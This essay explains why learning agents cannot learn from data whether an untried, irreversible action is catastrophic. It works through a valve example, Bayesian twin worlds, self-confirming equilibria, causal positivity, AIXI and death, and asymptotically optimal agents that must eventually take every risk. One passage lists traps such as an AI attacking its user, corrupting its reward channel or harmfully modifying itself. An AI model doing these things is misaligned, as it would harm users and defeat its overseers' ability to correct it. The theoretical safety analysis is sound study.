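# Beliefs about catastrophic actions that no training data can test

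## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

A learning agent improves its choices by observing their results. This works badly for an action that the agent has never taken and could not undo, because the agent would have to take the action to observe whether it is safe, and any damage would then be permanent. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent chooses actions to collect a numerical reward, treat this problem as part of "safe exploration". It also raises an old question in the theory of knowledge, which is what to believe without direct evidence. Most formal work on learning avoids the problem. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error.

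A small example shows most of the problem. An operator, who might be a person or a program, runs a plant. Routine actions earn a reward of 0.8 at every step, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). There is one valve the operator has never opened. In the safe world, opening it raises the reward to 0.9 from that step on. In the disaster world, opening it cuts the reward to 0 permanently, whatever the operator does afterwards. The operator must decide whether to open the valve without knowing which world is real.

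### The terms, with the valve as the case

The standard vocabulary comes from the general theory of reinforcement learning. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out this theory for environments that may contain states from which the agent cannot return. At each step the agent takes an *action*, here either a routine adjustment or opening the valve, and receives an observation, such as a gauge reading, and a reward. The *history* is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. After a thousand routine steps, the operator's history contains a thousand routine actions, each with its gauge reading and a reward of 0.8, but no record of what happens when the valve is open.

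A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action after each possible history. "Never open the valve" is a policy, and so is "work as usual for a hundred steps, then open it". A policy may also involve chance, such as a coin toss.

A *world-model* is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history and action. The operator has two world-models, the safe world and the disaster world. Both give probability 1 to a reward of 0.8 after a routine action, and they differ only in their predictions about the valve.

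The *prior* is the set of weights that the operator gives these world-models before seeing any data: p for the disaster world and 1 − p for the safe one. The *posterior* is the set of weights after seeing the data. To compute it, the operator multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the world-model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the operator opens the valve and receives a reward of 0.9. The disaster world gave that reward probability 0, so its weight drops to 0. A reward of 0 would raise its weight to 1, but the operator would learn the truth too late to use it. A routine step leaves p unchanged because both world-models give its outcome the same probability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove the same for a far more general agent and a "hell" where the reward is 0 forever.

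Comparing endless streams of reward takes one more device. Added up without limit, 0.8 for ever and 0.9 for ever both come to infinity. *Discounting* removes the problem by giving later rewards less weight: a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k of its face value, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. *Normalised value* is the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ, in expectation over whatever chance is involved. In the form that Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use, it is

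V = expected value of (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀ is the reward at the present step. The factor in front keeps values on the same 0-to-1 scale as the rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.8 at every step adds up to 80, and multiplying by 0.01 gives back 0.8. The present step then carries a weight of 0.01, and the first 459 steps together carry 99 per cent of the total.

### The operator's choice

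Routine work for ever has a value of 0.8 in either world. Opening the valve now has a value of 0.9 in the safe world and 0 in the disaster world, so its expected value is

0.9(1 − p) + 0 × p = 0.9(1 − p).

The value of opening exceeds 0.8 when p is below 1/9, or about 0.111. An operator whose prior on disaster is 0.10 puts that value at 0.81 and opens the valve, while one whose prior is 0.12 puts it at 0.792 and refrains. The two may have identical histories and do the same arithmetic, but they act in opposite ways because their priors, which neither has tested, differ by two percentage points.

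The discount factor drops out of the calculation because each option yields a constant reward from the moment of choice. The operator also gains nothing by waiting. Opening the valve after k routine steps has an expected value that is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.9(1 − p), so it never exceeds the larger of the two. For the operator with p = 0.10, and with γ = 0.99, waiting a hundred steps before opening the valve lowers the value from 0.81 to about 0.804. Waiting would help only if the operator learned something useful in the meantime.

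A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if it has the highest expected reward under the agent's own prior. Opening is Bayes-optimal when the operator gives the disaster world a probability of 0.10, and refraining is Bayes-optimal at 0.12, but neither choice is guaranteed to turn out well in the true world. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world. Refraining in the safe world has a regret of 0.1. Opening in the disaster world has a regret of 0.8, eight times as much, so the operator breaks even when the safe world is eight times as probable as the disaster world. At 0.10, the operator therefore accepts a one-in-ten chance of losing 0.8 for an expected advantage of 0.01.

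No policy can do well in both worlds. A policy that opens the valve at once with probability q has a regret of 0.1(1 − q) in the safe world and 0.8q in the disaster world. The best balance is at q = 1/9, where both regrets are about 0.089, and any other q increases one of them. Delay doesn't help either, since opening the valve later acts like a smaller q.

Theorists usually discuss a more extreme version. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 for ever. In a second environment, the two actions trade places. Plaut and colleagues call this structure the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives the two environments prior weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The Bayes-optimal agent then takes the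 action that is better in the more probable environment, and by its own prior it has a 40 per cent chance of ending up in the zero-reward state. The valve case is less extreme because the operator can always fall back on routine work. This makes it closer to most real decisions, where carrying on as before is at least possible.

The example leaves out other complications, none of which makes the operator's question easier. A real learner weighs many world-models, its outcomes are noisy, and the true world may not be among the ones it considers, although Leike's theory assumes that it is.

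### Untested, irreversible, catastrophic

The valve combines properties that people often confuse. An action is *untested* if no outcome of it appears in the learner's data. It is *irreversible* if nothing can later restore the earlier situation. It is *catastrophic*, or a *trap*, if it causes a large, permanent loss.

Irreversibility is the hardest of these ideas to define. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows one way. His *Irreversibility* (2010) offers two more useful meanings. The word can refer to the value of keeping options open for an uncertain future, or to the unique character of certain losses. His earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a separate precautionary principle for each kind of harm. Under the first, regulators should pay for an option to prevent a harm later if it may be irreversible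 and they know little about its size or likelihood. Under the second, they should take special care to guard against the worst case when the outcome may be catastrophic.

Work on learning agents tends to treat permanence as part of what "catastrophe" means. Plaut and colleagues use the word for an irreparable error, such as a self-driving car crash, which good driving afterwards cannot make up for. Kosoy calls a state a trap if entering it makes the agent's regret grow in proportion to the length of time over which the agent plans. The disaster world fits this definition because the agent loses 0.8 on every remaining step. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) model the same kind of harm without a trap state, as a single reward that may be arbitrarily negative while gains are capped.

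Two changes to the valve example show how much depends on the combination. In the first, if opening the valve goes badly, a safety device shuts it after one step at reward 0, and routine work resumes at 0.8. With γ = 0.99, a failed trial loses 0.008 and a success gains 0.1. The operator should open the valve even at a 92 per cent probability of failure, and will know one step later whether it failed. In the second, a bad opening is permanent but mild, lowering the reward from 0.8 to 0.79 for ever. The action is still untested and irreversible, but the operator should take it unless the probability of the bad outcome exceeds 10/11, about 91 per cent.

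A known catastrophe is even easier to handle. If opening the valve has already ruined an identical plant next door, the operator leaves this plant's valve shut, keeps the 0.8 and loses nothing by being cautious.

The original valve allows none of these ways out. The only direct test is to take the action that might cause the disaster, and the possible loss is too large to accept for the sake of learning. Refraining also loses the agent 0.1 at every step if the world is safe, and Liaw and Plaut stress that it gives the agent no information about what acting would have brought. As Plaut and colleagues describe the dilemma, the agent cannot neglect an unexplored action because it might lead to paradise, and cannot risk it because it might lead to disaster.

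### Why the case matters for AI

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list industrial control among the areas where exploration could do serious harm. They note that common exploration methods do nothing to avoid danger, since they pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising. Engineers often deal with this by hard-coding safeguards against known dangers. A robot helicopter, for example, can have a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues think this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. They doubt that anyone could list everything that might go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid.

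An agent could also practise in simulation, but Kosoy objects to relying on this because a simulation may not capture every intricacy of the physical world. Her examples are a spacecraft, surgery and a rescue, where even one fatal mistake is unacceptable. She argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of her research programme, that theories which exclude irreversible steps leave out something obviously real, such as jumping off a cliff.

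Traps are also among the main worries about more capable AI. An attack by the system on its user is a trap, as are corruption of the channel through which it receives observations or rewards and harmful changes it makes to itself. In each case, the developers may never get a chance to correct the error, and they would not want real examples in the training data.

The simple model fits these cases poorly in two ways. A system that corrupts its reward channel may record a higher reward than before, whereas in the valve example the reward drops to 0. The loss from corruption appears only when someone compares the recorded reward with the reward the designers meant to give. Self-modification is a problem because the standard model treats the agent as separate from its environment. Leike notes that this is accurate for a chess program but often false for agents in the real world, which are part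 of the environment they act on.

### Five answers

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make guarantees possible into three groups: the agent can recover from its errors, it knows enough in advance, or it can get help from outside. Views differ on what the operator should do. One is to open the valve and find out, because a learner that never tries anything new will miss much of what is worth having. Another is to use a prior that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and act on the resulting value of p. A third is to reason from related evidence, such as other valves, the plant's drawings and chemistry. Amodei and colleagues similarly suggest that someone curious about tigers should buy a book about them rather than a tiger. The pessimistic view is that the operator should assume the worst about anything unprecedented and leave the valve shut until there is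 good reason to think it safe. Finally, the operator can hand the decision to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that knows the plant, and learn from what the mentor does.

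## Why the data cannot separate a safe world from a disastrous one

The five answers disagree about how to fill a gap in the operator's evidence. The example has only two world-models, both certain about routine work, but the gap does not depend on that simplicity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) shows how to construct the same gap for almost any world and any event that has not happened yet.

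### A world and its twin

Whatever the true world is like, we can define a twin of it for any event E that has never happened. E can be a single action, such as opening the valve, or a particular sequence of actions and gauge readings over several weeks. Until E happens, every observation and reward has the same probability in the twin as in the true world. From the moment E happens, the reward in the twin is 0 at every step, forever.

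A world-model's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability that it gave to each outcome so far. Until E happens, those probabilities are the same for the true world and the twin. Dividing one weight by the other cancels them all and leaves only the priors:

weight of true world / weight of twin = prior of true world / prior of twin.

The ratio stays the same until E happens, however much data the learner collects and however well it reasons. World-models like these are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they give the same probability to everything the learner has seen but differ about something it hasn't seen.

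In the valve example, suppose the plant's owners lock the valve while the operator trains. The operator starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safe world, so p = 0.10. Each routine step multiplies the odds by 1/1, so after a million steps they are still 9 to 1. When the owners unlock the valve, the operator faces the same calculation as on its first day.

Random noise doesn't help distinguish the two worlds if it follows the same distribution in both. Suppose that in both worlds a gauge shows one of two readings at random, like a fair coin flip. Any particular record of a million readings has a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000 in each world, so this probability cancels when the worlds are compared.

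The cancellation must be exact. If the disaster world made each routine outcome just 0.1 per cent less probable than the safe world did, the odds in favour of the safe world would move from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1 after a thousand steps, and a million steps would all but rule out the disaster world. Routine data can therefore refute many disaster worlds, such as one in which dangerous pressure behind the valve shows up on a gauge, but not one whose disaster comes without warning, as the twin's does by construction.

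It is also only the ratio that stays fixed. Suppose the operator starts with three world-models: the safe world at 0.45, the disaster world at 0.05, and a third, at 0.50, in which routine work pays 0.7. One reward of 0.8 eliminates the third, and the other two rise to 0.90 and 0.10. The operator's belief in disaster has doubled, although it has learned nothing about the valve. Cohen and Hutter prove a related result. The chance that the true world's posterior weight ever falls to 1/c of its prior weight is at most 1/c. Because the twin's weight is a fixed multiple of the true world's, evidence that supports the truth keeps the twin alive too. (Their pessimistic agent exploits this: as long as it counts the twin among the plausible worlds, it expects nothing from E and avoids it.)

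A learner may be unable to leave such twins off its list of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose list contains every world-model that a program can compute within set limits on time and memory. A program for the twin runs the program for the true world and checks at each step whether E has happened. If the check takes little enough time and memory, the twin fits within the same limits. The learner can still give the twin a low prior weight because its description is longer. Simplicity priors are based on this idea, which is why Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle matters to them.

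This argument does not favour caution, because the same construction with a reward of 1 after E instead of 0 gives a twin world in which opening the valve leads to paradise. Routine data cannot rule out that world either.

### Accurate about its own policy

The constant odds are consistent with well-known results showing that a Bayesian learner's predictions approach the truth, because those results concern only what the learner gets to see.

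Pure prediction is the easiest case. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound for an idealised predictor with a simplicity prior: on an endless computable sequence, its total number of errors is at most about 1.4 times the length, in bits, of a program that generates the sequence. The predictor learns this well because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicts, whereas an agent partly chooses its own data.

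For agents, Leike's thesis proves *on-policy value convergence*. If the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, then with probability 1

predicted value of the agent's own policy − true value of that policy → 0

as the history grows. The proof is short in outline. The agent's overall prediction is an average of its world-models' predictions, weighted by its beliefs. At the start, it therefore gives any event at least w times the event's true probability, where w is the prior weight of the true world, and so never rules out something that can really happen. A classical theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the agent's predictions of the whole future merge with the true probabilities. Since a value is just an expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1, it can be no further out than the predictions are.

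*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains the reasoning through an outside observer watching the agent. Once the policy is fixed, the actions, observations and rewards form a single stream, and the observer only has to predict how it continues. But the stream contains only the results of actions the agent took. *Exploration Potential* (2016) warns that this kind of convergence does not mean the agent's model of the world becomes true. The agent might never learn the value of the best policy.

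The operator with p = 0.12 never opens the valve. Its forecast for routine work, 0.8, is exactly right. Its forecast for opening the valve is 0.792, while the true value is either 0.9 or 0, so the error is either 0.108 or 0.792 and will still be that large after a million steps. If the operator checked its past forecasts against what happened, it would find no error, because its forecast for opening the valve was never tested.

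An agent that overrates an action tends to take it and discover the mistake, but an agent that underrates an action may never try it, and Leike points out that it can therefore miss a much better policy. This makes optimism the safer error for a learner in most environments, but with the valve, the agent would discover its mistake by causing the disaster.

### False beliefs that experience never contradicts

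Economists study a version of this problem involving several people. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* distinguishes passive learning, in which people observe the consequences of what they were doing anyway, from active learning, which requires experiments. People often have little reason to experiment, and may remain worse off than if they knew more.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines this idea precisely. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play actually takes but may be false elsewhere. The more familiar Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs about what would follow if a player did something else. A cautious operator in the safe world is in a one-player version of a self-confirming equilibrium, because leaving the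 valve shut is the best response to its beliefs and nothing it sees contradicts them.

False beliefs about paths not taken can affect what people do, even under conditions once thought to prevent this. The 1993 paper included a theorem giving conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved it with a counterexample. Governments can also be misled by such beliefs. *Self Confirming Equilibrium and Lucas Critique*, which takes its examples from macroeconomics, observes that when nobody implements a policy because of a superstition about its effects, there is no new data, so the mistake is likely to last.

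*Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) examines how long such a mistake can last among people who are rational, patient and willing to experiment. Its example is the second law of the Code of Hammurabi, the ancient Babylonian legal code. Under this law, a man accused of a crime leaps into the river. If he sinks, his accuser takes his house. If he escapes unhurt, the accuser is put to death and the accused takes the accuser's house. The law appears to rest on a superstition that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Why did the lawgivers use a procedure that needs accusers, judges and a river, instead of just announcing that lightning would strike criminals?

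*Superstition and Rational Learning* models the river as a game. A suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If there is a crime, an accuser either names the culprit or lies and names an innocent person. The person named drowns with probability p, guilty or not, and if that person survives, the accuser receives the penalty instead. (This p is unrelated to the valve.) To illustrate the superstition with invented numbers, suppose p is 0.5, the penalty is a loss of 10, a crime is worth 2 to the criminal, and a lie is worth 2 to the liar.

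- If accusers tell the truth, a crime brings the suspect 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average, compared with 0 for staying honest.
- Telling the truth brings the accuser −0.5 × 10 = −5.
- Lying in fact brings the accuser 2 − 5 = −3, which is better than the truth.
- An accuser who thinks that the innocent never drown expects lying to bring 2 − 10 = −8, and so tells the truth.

The false belief that the river drowns the guilty more often than the innocent keeps accusers honest, and honest accusers deter crime. Because there is little crime, few people have to decide whom to accuse, so few discover that the river drowns the innocent just as often.

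Fudenberg and Levine then let generations of players learn. Young people start with a strong but not certain belief in the social norm. They update by Bayes' rule and care about a long future. Under the lightning norm, it is worthwhile for them to commit a few crimes early in life. Most learn that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and the norm collapses. The river norm can survive the same process. A young person who tries crime meets an honest accuser and learns that crime leaves them worse off. A young accuser could try a lie, but would have little chance to use what they learned, because they may not get to accuse anyone again for a lifetime. Testing the false belief about lightning takes one departure from normal behaviour, while testing the one about the river takes two. The proof covers a restricted class of games, and the river norm can still collapse if crimes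 keep happening for some outside reason and people are patient enough.

On this account, the operator should be able to correct its belief about the valve, which is only one action away from routine work, but it doesn't because a failed trial would take away all its remaining rounds. A young Babylonian who tests the lightning norm risks a penalty in one round and can use what he learns in all the rounds that remain, so patience makes experiments more attractive to him. For the operator, patience increases the weight of the possible gain and the possible loss equally, which is why the discount factor had no effect on its choice. The model also assumes that society keeps what the punished have learned. Fudenberg and Levine suggest thinking of a player as a criminal gang or a family, in which the survivors remember what happened to the others. An operator with the only plant of its kind has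 no counterpart that could learn from its failed trial.

### Treatments that nobody received

Statisticians who estimate the effects of treatments from records make the requirement explicit. They call it *positivity*, or overlap. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, writes it as

0 < Pr(A = 1 | L = l) < 1 for every observed value l.

Here A = 1 means a unit received the treatment, and L stands for the background characteristics the analyst adjusts for. Every group of similar units must include some that received the treatment and some that did not.

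Labrecque illustrates the problem with an invented programme of care in pregnancy. Deaths among newborns are 2.3 per 1,000 births in hospitals that use the programme and 2.6 in those that do not. Because the hospitals may differ in other ways, the analyst compares specialist (tertiary) hospitals with each other, and ordinary hospitals with each other. Suppose no ordinary hospital used the programme. The difference among specialist hospitals is 0, but the difference among ordinary hospitals cannot be estimated because they had no births under the programme.

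The gap is easy to miss because a single regression on all the hospitals, adjusted for hospital type, gives an effect of 0 that appears to apply to all of them. That estimate comes only from the specialist hospitals, and it is right for the others only if the programme works the same way there. A trained neural network will also give an answer about an untested action, and another network with the same test score may give a different answer.

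*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) distinguishes *practical* violations of positivity, in which the relevant cases are possible but very rare, from *structural* ones, in which the process that generates the data never produces them. A larger sample helps with a practical violation, where the data determine the effect only weakly, but under a structural violation the data do not determine the effect at any sample size. The operator's history has a structural violation, because its policy opens the valve with probability 0. The average reward after opening the valve is therefore undefined however many steps the history contains, since it is a sum over no cases divided by a count of 0.

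Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery*, work with a real example. US regulators have warned that anaesthetics late in pregnancy may harm the child's developing brain. An earlier study of national Medicaid records matched mothers who had their appendix or gallbladder removed during pregnancy with similar mothers who did not. Their children had a 31 per cent higher risk of a behavioural disorder. The records cover about 16.8 million births, yet they contain no mother who had the anaesthetic without the operation, or the operation without the anaesthetic. Pitts and colleagues describe the two exposures as observationally equivalent. They split the joint effect into a product:

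joint risk ratio = effect of surgery × effect of anaesthesia.

If the joint ratio is 1.31, the anaesthetic may be responsible for all of it (1 × 1.31) or none of it (1.31 × 1). Another 16 million births with the same pattern would leave both possibilities open.

To go further, Pitts and colleagues assume that surgery affects the child only through complications that the records show, such as infection, bleeding, a long hospital stay or premature birth, and that the anaesthetic's effect on the brain does not act through these. If so, they can use the complications to estimate how much surgery contributes and attribute the remainder to the anaesthetic. They call the assumptions strong, test how far the results change if one of them fails, and do not claim to have fully overcome the problem. This seems the right way to present such an estimate. It draws on real evidence, but the step from that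 evidence to the untested case depends on assumptions about how the body works that could not come from the records.

Analysts can also change the question, either by dropping the groups without overlap or by asking about a milder intervention that stays within the range of the data. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* notes that some call this "moving the goalposts". For the operator, it would mean estimating the value of routine work more precisely. Analysts can at least detect the gap. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* lists three assumptions behind causal estimates and remarks that positivity is the only one researchers can check directly against the data.

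### What survival teaches

So far, the learner has avoided the dangerous action. A learner that takes risks and survives does receive evidence, but it never observes the cases in which it died.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this with AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI is Bayes-optimal under a simplicity prior over all computable worlds. Its world-models are programs, and a program may stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.99, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of dying at that step. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward,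 dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever. The disaster world in the valve example is a death of this kind.

For every risky world there is a safe version, in which the possible observations have the same relative probabilities but the chance of death is zero. Each time the agent survives a risk, the odds shift towards the safe version. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a world with a 1 per cent chance of death at every step. Surviving a step multiplies the odds by 0.99. After 100 steps they are about 3.3 to 1, and after 1,000 steps they are about 1 to 2,600. Only death would be evidence for the risky world, and the agent cannot update its beliefs after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows approaches zero with probability 1, whatever the true risk.

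The agent's reasoning is sound. If a million agents are placed in worlds in the proportions that the prior gives, 900,000 are in risky worlds and 100,000 in safe ones. After 1,000 steps, about 39 agents are still alive in risky worlds, along with all 100,000 in safe ones, so a survivor who bets on safety is nearly always right. But the 39 are just as confident as the others, and each of them still has a 1 per cent chance of dying at the next step. Someone who knows that a world is risky, or who can count the dead from outside, should give little weight to a survivor's confidence.

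Survival on one path also gives no evidence about another. Martin and colleagues describe a world with a harmless action and a cliff. The agent never jumps, so it sees only the results of the harmless action, which are the same whether the cliff is deadly or safe. The odds between the two worlds therefore stay constant, as they do with the unopened valve. They write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal", meaning that it can become certain it will go on living while still believing that a jump could kill it.

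In this theory, whether an agent tries to avoid death can depend on a constant added to every reward. Adding such a constant ordinarily doesn't change which policy is best. It can when death is modeled as a shortfall in probability, because the shortfall always counts as a reward of 0 and doesn't move with the other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows the true world, a simpler case than AIXI, avoids actions that bring certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but takes them whenever it can if all rewards are negative.

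In the valve example, subtracting 1 from every reward changes the reward for routine work to −0.2 and the reward for opening the valve in the safe world to −0.1. If disaster is an ordinary state, its reward drops from 0 to −1, and the operator should still open the valve only when p is below 1/9. If disaster is a shortfall in probability, its value stays at 0, which is now the highest possible. Opening the valve is then worth −0.1(1 − p), which is better than routine work at every p and improves as disaster becomes more likely. In this second case, the change of scale makes the operator seek the disaster instead of avoiding it, even though its history and beliefs are the same.

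Leike and Hutter had treated these shortfalls as mainly a technical device, and wrote that it doesn't matter whether they are read as the agent's death or as the end of its environment. That holds for their own results, which keep rewards between 0 and 1. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use the effect as a tripwire, with an agent that ends itself once it becomes capable enough, though they concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. Designers who don't want their agent's attitude to death to depend on the reward scale can add an explicit death state to its world-models. They then have to choose the reward for that state themselves, since no agent can learn from its own experience how bad its death would be.

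## Try the action and find out

Under most reinforcement learning methods, the operator would open the valve. These methods follow *optimism under uncertainty*, which means that an agent with little data about an action should assume the best outcome its data still allow. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) gives the reasoning: if the optimism is right, the agent has no regret, and if it is wrong, the agent quickly learns this and avoids the action in future. An operator who never opens the valve doesn't get the data that would show whether the caution was mistaken.

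The case for optimism is very strong when failures do little harm, as with the safety device that shuts the valve after one bad step. Even if a bad opening stopped the plant for 1,000 steps, the operator would lose only 800 units of reward, compared with 100,000 over a million undiscounted steps if it never opened a good valve. The operator hardly needs a belief about the valve before trying it, and after one trial its prior no longer matters.

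Spare copies have a similar effect. An operator with 100 identical plants can risk one of them to learn about all of them. A bad opening loses 0.8 per step in one plant, while a good one gains 0.1 per step in each of the 100. The trial is worthwhile up to a 93 per cent probability of disaster, compared with 11 per cent for an operator with a single plant. A simulator that resets after every failure reduces the loss from a failed trial even further.

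David Silver and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement-learning researchers, apply similar reasoning to AI systems that act in the world. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they suggest that these systems could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust. They also expect slow real-world processes, such as medical studies, to hold back reckless progress. This is plausible for any mistake after which someone can still adjust.

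### What the guarantees assume

Theorists have proved that optimism works, under certain conditions. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, cite a bound for an optimistic algorithm called UCRL2. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its total regret after T steps is at most about

D × S × √(A × T)

where S is the number of states the world can be in, A is the number of actions, and D is the world's *diameter*. As *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) explains, the diameter measures how long an agent needs to get from one state to another under a suitable policy. It is set by the hardest such journey. Running the algorithm four times as long only doubles the bound, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

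If repairing the plant takes 1,000 steps, D is about 1,000. If it takes a million, the bound is a thousand times larger. If nobody can repair the plant, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Theorists call a world with a finite diameter *communicating*. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* uses a closely related term, *ergodic*, for a world where a suitable policy can reach every state from every other with probability 1. An ergodic world contains no traps, so assuming ergodicity rules out the valve problem.

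The same assumption comes in other forms. In *episodic* learning, the world returns to its starting state at regular intervals. In bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among a few actions, theorists usually assume that rewards are bounded, so no single choice can do too much harm. Liaw and Plaut give an example without that bound, in which an agent may decline to act, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward of 1 minus a multiple of how unfamiliar the situation is. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average unfamiliarity infinite, an algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Standard bandit algorithms have the same problem because they begin by trying every action at least once.

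These assumptions are often true. If a robot arm knocks over a block in a laboratory, a technician can put it back. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who wrote the "curiosity" paper, point out that an algorithm designed for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in one that isn't ergodic, whereas algorithms designed for one kind of random noise often do only slightly worse with another. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration.

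### Curiosity and the cat

Perhaps low regret is too much to ask when traps exist. A weaker standard, *asymptotic optimality*, asks only that an agent eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world,

V*(history) − V^π(history) → 0 with probability 1,

where V* is the highest value that any policy could obtain from that history onwards, and V^π is the value of the agent's own policy. The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time go to zero.

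Even this standard requires the operator to open the valve. In the safe world, the gap stays at 0.1 until the valve is opened, so an asymptotically optimal operator must eventually open it. But the disaster world produces the same history until then, so the same policy opens the valve there too. Every policy then earns 0 forever, so V* drops to 0 and the gap closes. This operator therefore meets the standard in both worlds, despite ruining the plant in the disaster world, while an operator who never opens the valve fails the standard in the safe world.

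Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge this oddity, writing that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". Plaut and colleagues object to a similar feature in definitions of regret that compare the agent with a better policy only from states the agent has already reached. Under these definitions, an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful, since all its actions are equally good.

The main theorem in the "curiosity" paper assumes that the true world contains *No Heaven*, meaning that no course of action leads to a value approaching 1, the maximum. The valve example satisfies this, since its best value is 0.9. Then, for any event E, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause E or lose access to it. Losing access means that, after some time, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to bring about E with even a small fixed probability.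 If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

The proof depends on showing that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent pulls a lever in a control room n times and then never again, although it could. In the true world's paradise twin, the reward is 1 forever after pull n + 1. If a program can compute the true world, a program can also compute the twin, so the agent must do well there too. Pulling the lever again in the twin has a value of 1, but the agent never does so, and its value stays below 1 because the true world contains no heaven. The gap doesn't close, so the agent fails the standard in the twin. To meet the standard, it must pull the lever again, and it does the same in the true world because the two worlds have looked the same so far.

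The argument works for every n, so the agent pulls the lever infinitely often. A pull that doesn't bring paradise refutes only the twin that predicted paradise on that pull, and another twin predicts it on the next. The same reasoning applies to any finite sequence of actions that a program could specify, in any situation that keeps recurring.

Some of these sequences may be dangerous. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He didn't jump, though an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

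The theorem sets no date for the agent's destruction, which could come long after any period of practical interest. Losing the means to destroy itself could also be harmless to an agent, as it would be to a chess program. Cohen, Catt and Hutter reply that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a huge amount of capacity, since even a pen gives a person the means to harm themselves. Dropping the No Heaven assumption doesn't help a designer much, because the result still applies to every asymptotically optimal agent the three know of.

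The more promising response is to give up the standard. The standard requires success in every computable world, including twins that nobody has reason to believe in, which forces the agent to keep exploring. A Bayes-optimal agent may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and the paper's own proposal, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Priors that no agent can learn

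A designer could weaken the requirement to good performance on average over the worlds in a particular prior. The prior is *learnable* if some policy's expected regret under it goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient (as γ approaches 1).

Kosoy's pair of worlds, in which each world's safe action is the other's trap, shows why traps usually prevent this. Suppose an agent begins with the action that is safe in the first world with probability q. As γ approaches 1, its regret is at least 1 − q in the first world and at least q in the second. If each world has a prior weight of w, the expected regret is at least

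w(1 − q) + wq = w,

whatever the value of q. With weights of one half, the agent can expect to lose at least half of the available reward. More patience doesn't reduce this loss, because the first action settles everything. Adding other worlds to the prior doesn't remove it either, as long as the pair keeps its weight. The operator with p = 0.10 has the same problem on a smaller scale: its expected regret is 0.08 if it opens the valve and 0.09 if it never does.

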